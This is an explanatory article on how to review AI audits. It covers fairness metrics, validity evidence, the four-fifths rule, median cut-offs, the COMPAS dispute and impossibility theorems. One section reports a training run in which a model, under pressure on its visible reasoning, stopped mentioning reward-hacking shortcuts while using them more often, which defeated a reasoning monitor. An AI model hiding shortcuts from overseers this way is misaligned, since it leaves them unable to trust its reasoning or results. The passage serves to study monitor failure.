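# Auditing the Audit: How to Check the Metrics, Data and Procedure Behind an AI Audit

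## What an AI audit measures and where it can go wrong

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against a stated claim or standard that ends with a finding. The system might be a program that ranks job applicants, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or a chatbot that its developer describes as safe. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write that auditors assess fairness, security, transparency and performance, among other things. They also note that AI auditing lacks the standard tools and metrics of financial auditing, so auditors mostly choose their own.

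To measure an AI system, an auditor chooses a metric, the cases to compute it on and the threshold between a good result and a bad one. A poor choice of any of these can lead the audit to fail a sound system or pass a faulty one. A review looks for such errors by examining whether the audit's metric, data and procedure support its finding.

### Who carries out audits, and who uses them

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI audits or related work. It sorts auditors by their relationship to the company being audited. Internal teams carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people who have no contract with the company carry out third-party audits.

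Internal teams have the best access but seldom publish. One internal review became public in 2018, when news came out that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after finding that it discriminated against women. Contractors fall between internal and outside auditors, and their work has caused the most argument over how audits should be labelled. The researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Critics then objected in an open letter that pymetrics had marketed the result as a third-party audit, though the company had funded the work and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. The best-known outside audit is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. It found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it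 did white defendants.

The auditor's position mostly determines what evidence is available to someone judging a result. It does not show whether the result is right, because an outsider can pick a bad metric as easily as a developer can.

The finding may go to the company, the public, a regulator or a court. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems, in some cases by an outside "notified body", and New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that audits for uses like these must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because people need something to act on. A risk assessment, by contrast, can end in an open list of concerns. The paper also distinguishes audits where the auditor tests the system directly from those where the developer runs the tests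 and the auditor checks the paperwork. Anyone reviewing the second kind of audit is two steps removed from the system, because the auditor relied on the developer's tests.

Access is a bigger problem in audits of the largest models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Every audit rests on assumptions that a reader must accept before trusting the auditor's conclusion, even if they are unstated. The paper proposes graded assurance levels, with these assumptions spelled out for each level.

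### From claim to verdict

A vendor might claim that its tool, which scores job applications and advances the best to interview, treats men and women fairly. Fair treatment is the construct, which the auditor wants to measure but cannot observe directly. The auditor therefore chooses a metric, a number that stands for the construct, such as the share of women who advance compared with the share of men. Computing the metric requires validation data, the cases on which the auditor tests the tool, and group labels, which record or estimate who is a man and who is a woman. Many metrics also require outcome labels, the recorded answers, such as later job ratings, against which the auditor scores each prediction. The calculation gives an estimate, which would differ slightly with other applicants. The auditor then compares the estimate with a threshold to reach a verdict of pass or fail.

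A safety audit of a language model has nearly the same parts. If the claim is that the model refuses dangerous requests, the metric is the share of test prompts it refuses, the validation data are the prompts, and the outcome labels are a grader's decisions about what counts as a refusal. The auditor needs group labels only to compare groups, such as users of different languages.

An error at any link can lead the auditor to flag a system that has no fault (a false alarm) or to miss a real fault. The hiring tool gives an example of each.

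| Link | How it can raise a false alarm | How it can hide a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The auditor holds the vendor to a promise about final hires, which depend on human interviewers. | The vendor claims only that the tool does not take sex as an input. It can still screen out women. |
| Construct | The auditor counts every difference in results as unfair, even one that follows from a licence the job requires. | The auditor counts only rejections, while the women who advance go to worse-paid openings. |
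| Metric | The metric compares numbers of men and women, not rates, and fewer women applied. | The metric compares average scores, which match, but few women score above the cut-off. |
| Validation data | The test applicants come from one office with an unusual pool. | The test applicants are all recent graduates, and the tool marks down career breaks. |
| Outcome labels | Managers overrated women's work, so the tool appears to reject capable women. | Managers underrated women's work, so the tool's rejections look correct. |
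| Group labels | The auditor guesses sex from first names and puts many rejected men among the women. | Random errors in the guesses mix the two groups and shrink the gap between them. |
| Estimate | With twenty applicants, chance alone opens a wide gap. | With twenty applicants, a real gap is lost in the noise. |
| Verdict | The threshold is so strict that ordinary variation crosses it. | The auditor picks the threshold after seeing the result. |

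A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell any of these errors from a correct result. Checking only the surprising results is not enough, because the same kinds of error can produce a reassuring pass or an alarming fail. Two faults can also cancel out, so that the auditor reaches the right verdict by luck and the same procedure may give a wrong one in the next audit.

### Reliability and validity

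Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when someone repeats it. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct the auditor says it measures. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow the question "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

Measuring a person's height shows the difference between reliability and validity. If we measure a woman in shoes on Monday and barefoot on Tuesday, the readings may differ by several centimetres, so the procedure is unreliable. If we measure her every morning in the same five-centimetre heels, the readings agree closely and are reliable, but they all overstate her barefoot height by five centimetres. The same readings may be exactly right for working out how much headroom she needs at work. Validity therefore depends on what one wants to know. It also comes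 in degrees, which is why people support it with several kinds of evidence rather than one test.

Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error. Splitting the error in two makes the difference between the concepts plain:

reading = true height + constant error + chance error

The average of chance errors approaches zero as the number of readings grows. A constant error, such as the height added by a person's heels, is the same in every reading, so it stays in the average. More data can therefore make an estimate steadier without bringing it closer to the truth.

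A constant error does more harm when it differs between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. Suppose men add three centimetres on average and women add one. A comparison of the sexes based on those profiles would overstate the height gap by two centimetres, however many profiles it included. Fairness audits nearly always compare groups, so reviewers should worry about this kind of error most.

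Poor reliability is often the first visible sign of trouble. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the following year. The teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. However, a changed result does not always mean the procedure is bad, since a vendor may, for example, update a hiring tool between two audits.

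### The basic rates

Most fairness metrics come from counting four kinds of decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and suppose that somebody knows which of them would do it well. (In practice employers rarely learn this about the people they turn away.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, advanced | 40 | 35 |
| Suitable, rejected | 10 | 15 |
| Unsuitable, advanced | 10 | 5 |
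| Unsuitable, rejected | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Advancing someone is a positive prediction: in effect the tool predicts that the person is suitable. Five rates follow from the counts.

| Rate | How to compute it | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | advanced ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Base rate | suitable ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 0.50 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | suitable and advanced ÷ suitable | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
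| False positive rate | unsuitable and advanced ÷ unsuitable | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | suitable and advanced ÷ advanced | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/40 = 0.875 |

The false positive rate describes the tool's mistakes about people, while an audit's false alarm rate is how often auditors using a given procedure flag a system that has no fault.

In this example, men and women are equally likely to be suitable, but a suitable man has an 80% chance of advancing and a suitable woman has a 70% chance. The women who advance are suitable more often than the men who advance, as one would expect if the tool applied a stricter standard to women. An auditor who looked only at the last row might report that the tool works better for women.

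The impact ratio, the most widely used fairness metric in hiring, can be calculated from the top row alone. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here 50 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure works against the group. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it is not flagged. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.39 / 0.5 = 0.78, low enough to be flagged.

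The impact ratio does not account for who is suitable. Suppose the men's results stay the same, but only 40 of the 100 women are suitable. Of these, 32 advance, along with 8 of the 60 unsuitable women. As before, 40 women advance and the ratio is 0.8. But now suitable women have the same 80% chance of advancing as suitable men, and 80% of positive predictions are correct for both sexes. Two quite different tools can therefore have the same impact ratio, and an auditor cannot tell from the ratio alone which one they have tested.

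The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which make exceptions for small numbers and for narrower gaps that are still significant. Its legal standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department, which had adopted the guidelines alongside the EEOC, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal results, whatever the employer intended) are unconstitutional. The EEOC projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The statute behind the guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. A growing number of jurisdictions also require bias audits of hiring tools, so auditors will probably keep using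 the calculation after the federal rule is gone.

### Where the concern came from

Psychologists and education researchers faced these problems long before anyone audited software, because they also study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Their standards reached employment law early. The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule also call for evidence of validity for any selection test with an adverse impact, and they refer employers to the American Psychological Association's 1974 testing standards for how to produce it.

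Computer science mostly lacked this tradition until Jacobs and Wallach argued for it in 2021. They argued that researchers tend to confuse a construct with the number used to measure it, and that many of the harms in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the two. One of their examples is models that choose patients for extra medical care, many of which used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because of different access to care, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. An auditor who scored that model against recorded costs could have passed it.

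Jacobs and Wallach were writing about AI systems in general, but their questions also apply to audits because an auditor, too, puts a number on something unobservable. *Who Audits the Auditors?* focused on institutions, calling for auditors to disclose the key parts of their findings for peer review and for a formal system to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" for the problem that doubt moves from the audited company to the auditor, who then needs auditing too. A review escapes this regress only to the extent that it rests on evidence other people can check for themselves, rather than on the reviewer's standing.

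Research on audits themselves is still new. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own audits of five safety benchmarks and found that hidden implementation details could produce a conclusion by themselves. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out requirements that practitioners judged relevant, but acknowledges that their judgment does not show the requirements improve a real audit. For now, the case for reviewing audits is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular checklist works.

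### The order of checks

A review first checks whether the metric measures what the auditor claims and whether it applies in the setting at all, because no amount of data can fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. A reviewer can often judge both from the audit report alone. With the data in hand, the reviewer checks whether the validation data represent the people and uses in question, whether the recorded outcomes are right, whether the auditor knew people's group membership well enough, and whether the sample can support the verdict. The remaining checks need the code or access to the system. The reviewer runs the audit procedure on cases with known answers to learn how often it raises false alarms and how often it catches real faults, then repeats the whole audit without changing anything of substance to see how much the result changes.

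## Does the metric measure what the audit claims?

A reviewer starts by writing the audit's claim in one sentence next to the metric. An audit report may put the claim in its headline and the metric's formula in an appendix, which makes a mismatch easy to overlook.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, recommend a template by Chouldechova and colleagues with four blanks: the amount to measure (a rate, an average, a score), the concept, the instances in which to look for it, and the population they come from. For the vendor whose tool picks applicants for interview, a reviewer might write: "The audit measures the gap in the chance of an interview between equally suitable men and women, in the tool's decisions, among people who apply for this employer's warehouse jobs." Suppose the auditor's metric is the women's selection rate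 divided by the men's, computed on last year's applicants to all of the vendor's customers. The reviewer should then tell the auditor that the metric doesn't account for suitability and that the applicants come from a different population.

To compare the metric with the claim, the reviewer needs the exact formula, including who is counted in the numerator and denominator of each fraction, and any cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Sometimes the claim is too vague to compare. If a developer says only that its chatbot is "safe", without saying from what or for whom, no metric could support or contradict the claim.

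### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, which they drew from political science, education and psychology. Each gives a reviewer a question to ask about an audit's metric.

The simplest check is face validity, which means that the metric and its results look plausible to someone who knows the setting. Truong and colleagues give an example that fails, taken from Blodgett and colleagues' critique of fairness benchmarks. One test item for stereotyping asked whether an exchange student's liking for Norwegian salmon affected their choice of extracurricular activities, and it is hard to see whom a wrong answer would harm. This kind of check, which Jacobs and Wallach call a "sniff test", is subjective, so passing it is only weak evidence of validity, but a metric that fails it is unlikely to do well on the other checks.

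A metric has content validity if it includes everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. The auditor must first say which meaning of the construct they are using, because people disagree about what fairness is, and some definitions cannot all hold at once. Two common definitions are treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike. Suppose a tool rejects ten well-qualified women and advances ten weaker ones in their place. The women's selection rate does not change, and neither does the impact ratio, so the ratio cannot support a claim about how the tool treats individuals. The auditor must also combine the metric's components sensibly. If women advance at 1.3 times the men's rate for clerical jobs and 0.7 times for management jobs, an auditor who averages the two ratios will report 1.0, which would indicate equal rates, even though the rates differ in both job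 types.

To check convergent validity, the reviewer asks whether the metric agrees with other validated measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who got a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measure is good. For example, two risk scores that count arrests as crimes will probably agree, but both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

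A metric lacks discriminant validity if it responds to something it should not. Truong and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues in which measures of toxic language that did not account for dialect flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. An auditor who used such a measure to compare how politely a chatbot answers different communities would partly be measuring dialect.

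A metric has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. If one chatbot refuses dangerous requests far more often than another in an audit, its users should get dangerous material from it less often in practice. If records of real use show no such difference, the refusal rate is a poor guide to safety. This is a stricter test than checking that the refusal rate stays similar on new prompts of the same type, because those prompts could be unrealistic in the same way.

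Hypothesis validity is similar, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the boundary between the two is blurred. The reviewer checks whether the results support what people already have good reason to believe. Suppose a vendor removes a rule that marked down career breaks, which women take more often, and the audited gap between men and women does not change. Either the belief about the rule was wrong or the metric cannot detect its effect. Exceptions can also reveal something the metric leaves out. If a researcher uses income to measure social status, students from wealthy families will look surprisingly healthy for their measured status, because income does not include family wealth.

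The last kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. When school districts used effectiveness scores to decide which teachers to keep, some teachers taught to the test and some schools manipulated their scores. Similarly, a vendor could adjust a tool until it passes an audit without making it any fairer. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer knew the metric in advance and tuned the system to it.

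### A median score that hides a gap

New York City's rules for bias audits include a metric that can fail to measure what the audit claims. Some hiring tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor computes the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and uses it in place of the selection rate in the impact ratio. The median is convenient because a vendor's customers may use different cut-offs. But few employers interview half of their applicants, so the impact ratio at the median may differ from the ratio at the cut-offs they use.

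Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores with a mean of 0. Group A's scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.3 against 1.0 for group B. The share of a group above a cut-off *c* is

share above *c* = 1 − Φ(*c* / standard deviation)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. At a cut-off of 1.5, group A's share is 1 − Φ(1.15), or about 12.4%, and group B's is 1 − Φ(1.5), or about 6.7%.

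| Employer's cut-off | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 35.0% | 30.9% | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 22.1% | 15.9% | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 12.4% | 6.7% | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 6.2% | 2.3% | 0.37 |

An auditor who follows the rule reports a ratio of 1.0, the best possible result. An employer who advances only applicants who score above 1.5, roughly the top tenth, gets a ratio of 0.54. The ratio falls below four-fifths once the cut-off exceeds about 0.76, so any employer who advances fewer than about a quarter of applicants would fail the four-fifths rule despite the tool's perfect audit result.

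Using the median as the cut-off can also make an auditor report a disparity that doesn't exist at the employer's cut-off. If group A's mean drops to −0.45 and group B stays the same, 6.7% of each group scores above 1.5, so an employer with that cut-off advances both groups at the same rate. But only 42% of group A scores above the overall median, against 58% of group B, so the auditor reports a ratio of 0.73.

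More applicants would not help in either case, because the metric describes a decision that the employer does not make. A reviewer can easily fix this by asking for each group's score distribution and the cut-offs that employers actually use, then recomputing the ratio at each cut-off. If an employer takes the top 20 applicants rather than using a fixed cut-off, the reviewer can compute the ratio from past top-20 groups.

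### A tool that judges badly can look unbiased

Even at the right cut-off, equal results may have a cause other than fairness. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight chatbots that managers might use to screen résumés, all free to use in mid-2025. He wrote three fictitious résumés: a strong one for a finance director's job, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager's job, and a weak one for a senior job in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters ranked them in that order. Webster made 18 copies of each résumé, each with a different name chosen to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and compared their ratings (from 1 to 100) with those for an unnamed copy. He submitted every named copy to each chatbot three times, in a new chat each time.

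Adding a name to a résumé changed some chatbots' ratings much more than others'. The fast version of Google's Gemini rated the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name, depending on the group. xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o looked much alike on the bias test alone. On the two better résumés, the average difference was zero for Grok 3 across all six combinations of race and sex, and never more than 1.6 points for GPT-4o. Both rated the weak résumé up to about five points lower with a name.

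Webster then had the models rate each nameless résumé for the other two jobs as well as its own. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok 3 gave the same résumés 92, 92 and 89. Across all the pairings, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and none of the variation in Grok 3's.

A further test suggested why. Webster wrote two résumés for service workers with no finance experience and submitted both for the finance director job. One was plain, and the other was full of finance terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok 3 rated the plain one 15 and the absurd one 92, while GPT-4o rated both low.

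The score of 15 shows that Grok 3 could tell some candidates apart, so "incompetent" is a little too strong. It seems to have rewarded professional vocabulary regardless of the job. The study covered only three jobs and used general chatbots that newer models have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about any hiring tool on sale now, but the argument does not depend on those models.

If an employer tosses a coin for each of 100 men and 100 women, half of each group suitable, then on average 50 men and 50 women advance and the impact ratio is 1.0. But suitable and unsuitable applicants have the same 50% chance of advancing, so the procedure cannot pick out suitable people. Comparing error rates between men and women does not reveal this either, because those rates are also equal. The reviewer has to compare the rates at which suitable and unsuitable applicants advance within each group.

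If the vendor claims only that the tool does not favour men over women, equal rates support the claim, even if the tool picks applicants at random, since one could reasonably call a lottery the fairest procedure there is. Equal rates do not support the claim that the tool judges applicants fairly on their merits, which is probably what an employer thinks it is buying. To check that claim, Webster wants auditors to test competence as well as bias. Mismatched and keyword-stuffed résumés are an easy way to do this, though he describes them as a minimum. Failing this test shows that a tool is unfit for the job, but passing it shows only minimal competence.

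### Metrics for generative AI that disagree

A hiring tool at least produces a decision to count. A chatbot produces text, and auditors have to decide which features of the text amount to unfair treatment. Truong and colleagues compare three published metrics that are all supposed to detect stereotyping:

- One counts the words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from descriptions of a dominant group.
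- Another has the model complete a sentence such as "My friend is a baker and we" 50 times, repeats this with "accountant", and measures the distance between the two sets of sentiment scores, which rate how positive each completion is.
- The third looks up words in a list that psychologists have scored for emotions such as joy, fear and disgust, and takes a weighted average.

A word count cannot be converted into a distance between sentiment scores, and none of the three has a threshold for an acceptable result. They can also give opposite results. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to describe itself as a Black woman writes of "rich, melanin-infused skin glowing softly". Under the word count, this is a sign of stereotyping because the model dwells on appearance, but a sentiment score would probably be high because the words are flattering.

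Truong and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of disagreement and ran no experiment of their own. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that benchmarks for the same bias gave inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently, and found that capable models often don't. Their results contradicted those of popular fairness benchmarks.

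Disagreement does not show which metric is wrong. They may all be measuring real but different things under the name of stereotyping. To separate them, Truong and colleagues adapt a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. A system is fair in this sense if, for any two groups *s* and *s′* and every level of *d*,

*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s′*, *d*)

Here *b* is the benefit or harm a person receives, and *F* is the distribution of *b*, or how often people receive each amount. The letter *s* stands for characteristics that should make no difference, such as race, and *d* for factors that justify different treatment, such as need. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects, whatever their group.

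An auditor still has to decide what belongs under each letter, but the formula makes those assumptions visible. All three stereotyping metrics leave *d* empty, so every difference counts as unfair. If a model writes about a tired janitor and a relaxed office worker, the difference in emotion scores counts as unfair, even though it may only reflect the two jobs. A reviewer can ask the auditor to state *b*, *s* and *d*, to say whether the people affected would agree with those choices, and to disclose any other metrics they tried. The result is weak evidence if the auditor computed three metrics and reported only the most favourable one.

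Auditors also need to justify the threshold, which depends on how the system is used. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive content in 1% of replies might be tolerable in a general assistant but a serious harm in a mental health service.

### A safety metric that improved as behaviour got worse

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety auditors can search this text for signs of cheating. One form of cheating is taking a shortcut that earns a high training score without doing the task properly. The number of times a model discusses shortcuts is an obvious metric for how often it takes them.

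Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a case where this metric fails. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning itself. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

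An auditor who saw only the model's reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google removed what it calls "thought visibility", the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier decline. The metric may have been reasonably reliable before training put pressure on it.

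This is a failure of convergent validity, and Google could detect it only because it had a second measure, based on the solutions themselves. That measure is also imperfect, since a solution can have a feature associated with shortcuts without using one. But the two measures have different weaknesses, and when they move in opposite directions, a reviewer should not accept the reassuring one without an explanation. It also helps to ask what else could make the reassuring measure improve. Here, the model could stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them.

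### "No metric is perfect"

No number captures all of fairness or safety, and an auditor may object that a reviewer who looks for gaps will therefore always find some. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the usual fairness metrics, which compare rates between groups within one system, leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness, including any remedy for past injustice. If a metric had to capture all of that, every fairness audit would fail.

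The reviewer only needs to decide whether the metric supports the auditor's claim. A median ratio of 1.0 is good evidence that two groups are equally likely to score in the top half. It becomes misleading when the auditor concludes from it that employers who use the tool will select the two groups at the same rate. The auditor can fix this by narrowing the claim or computing the ratio at the cut-offs employers use.

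A claim can become so narrow that it no longer helps anyone make a decision. If an employer interviews one in ten applicants, a fact about the top half is of little use in choosing a tool. A vendor may also advertise the narrow result as "passed an independent bias audit", which most people will take to mean much more. A reviewer should therefore compare the metric with both the careful wording in the report and the claim as its users will understand it.

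An auditor can usually leave a flaw alone if correcting it could not plausibly change the verdict. If a tool rounds its scores to whole numbers and the impact ratio moves from 0.93 to 0.92, the flaw does not matter under a four-fifths threshold, because both ratios are above 0.8. But moving from the median to the employer's own cut-off took the ratio from 1.0 to 0.54, well below that threshold, so an auditor who knew about that gap could not excuse it by saying that all metrics have limits.

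## Limits on where fairness metrics apply

A fairness metric can match an audit's claim exactly and still mislead in a particular setting, because each metric depends on an assumption about the people it compares. For example, a metric may assume that both groups contain similar shares of suitable applicants. An auditor can still compute the metric when that assumption is false. Requiring a tool to pass every metric does not solve the problem, because several common metrics cannot all be satisfied when base rates differ between groups.

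### Three families of metrics

Most metrics that compare groups belong to one of three families, which researchers call independence, separation and sufficiency:

- Equal selection rates (independence): the tool advances the same share of each group. The impact ratio measures how far a tool is from this.
- Equal error rates (separation): suitable people have the same chance of advancing whatever their group, and so do unsuitable people.
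- Equal meaning of a score (sufficiency): among people with the same score, the same share turns out to be suitable in each group. If that share equals the score, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 are suitable, the score is calibrated. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right.

Many legal and professional frameworks rely on selection rates because an auditor can compare them without outcome labels, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026). Selection rates are informative when no trustworthy labels exist, or when the claim is about who gets access to something. They are a poor guide to whether a tool judges people correctly, since the groups may differ in suitability for reasons the tool did not cause.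 In its principles for selection tests, the American Psychological Association explicitly rejects the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) points out. The association instead considers whether a test systematically over- or underpredicts for one group.

Error rates are informative when the mistake itself causes the harm, as when a court detains someone who would not have reoffended. To compute them, the auditor needs reliable labels for everyone, including the people the tool rejected, and these labels are often missing.

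The meaning of a score matters most when a person reads the score and acts on it. A judge who sees a 7 should not need to know the defendant's group to judge the risk. But a score can be calibrated and still exclude a group. Suppose half the members of each group have a 90% chance of doing a job well, and the other half have a 10% chance. A vendor has detailed records on group A and scores its members 0.9 or 0.1, but it has almost no records on group B, so it scores everyone there 0.5. All of these scores are calibrated, since half of group B would do the job well. An employer who interviews only people with scores above 0.6 will interview half of group A and nobody from group B.

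### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between fairness metrics began in 2016 with ProPublica's audit of COMPAS. ProPublica found that the tool had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

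ProPublica compared error rates across groups, and Northpointe compared what a given score meant for each group. Leaving aside later questions about how ProPublica processed its data, both could be right about their own metric. In 2017 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that no score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions the same year. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how psychologists studying educational and employment tests had already shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

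### What unequal base rates force

Chouldechova's result follows from a few lines of counting. In this example, a positive prediction is bad for the defendant, because it means the tool flags them as likely to reoffend.

Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom will reoffend. The tool misses some of them, and the share it misses is the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people. Of everyone it flags, a share PPV are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend. The *N* cancels, which leaves the identity that Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, quote from Chouldechova:

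FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of those) | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total (so that 70% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
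| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, even though the tool's flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. The developer can close this gap only by creating another. If both groups have a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 30%, the tool will wrongly flag 210 people in group B, and only half of its flags there will be correct. If the developer instead lowers group A's false positive rate to 12.9% and keeps PPV at 0.7, the tool will miss 70% of the people in group A who reoffend. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or if it never flags anyone correctly.

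The reviewer can also use the identity to check the report's arithmetic quickly. If an audit report lists all four quantities for a group, they must satisfy the identity, apart from rounding. If a report gives a base rate of 0.3, a PPV of 0.7, an FNR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.2, either it contains a mistake or the auditor computed the rates on different sets of people.

### Equal selection rates conflict with both

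Equal selection rates run into the same trouble. A group's selection rate is

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

where TPR is the true positive rate. Go back to hiring, and suppose a tool advances 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, and the impact ratio is 0.76. The tool fails the four-fifths rule with exactly equal error rates.

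The gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To close it while keeping error rates equal across groups, the developer would have to make TPR equal FPR, which means advancing unsuitable people as often as suitable ones. Bargh and colleagues give an example in which 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers apply for mortgages, and 33% of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers repay on time. A classifier that preselects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group has equal selection rates and equal error rates, but it is no better than a lottery.

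When groups have different base rates, a calibrated score cannot give them equal selection rates at every cut-off. The average score within each group must equal that group's base rate, so groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 must have different score distributions. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that any two of the three families of fairness metrics conflict in this way when base rates differ, unless the scores are perfect or useless.

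The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones in every language. If 10% of requests in one language are dangerous and 2% in another, it will refuse 13.5% of requests in the first and 6.7% in the second. An auditor who compares only the overall refusal rates will report that the chatbot treats speakers of the first language twice as harshly.

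### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a longer checklist cannot settle the matter in general. If two groups' data differ at all, a tool can pass any finite checklist of criteria and still fail some other criterion. Unlike the earlier results, this holds even when the base rates are equal.

They represent each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, with an arrow *δ* running from one group's point to the other's. Each criterion *v* is a direction in that space, and ⟨*v*, *δ*⟩ is how far the arrow extends in that direction. If the arrow is at right angles to the criterion, the auditor measures a gap of zero and the criterion passes. An arrow can be at right angles to every direction on the checklist and still have some length, ‖*δ*‖:

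if ⟨*v*₁, *δ*⟩ = … = ⟨*v*ₘ, *δ*⟩ = 0 and *δ* ≠ 0, then *v* = *δ*/‖*δ*‖ gives ⟨*v*, *δ*⟩ = ‖*δ*‖ > 0

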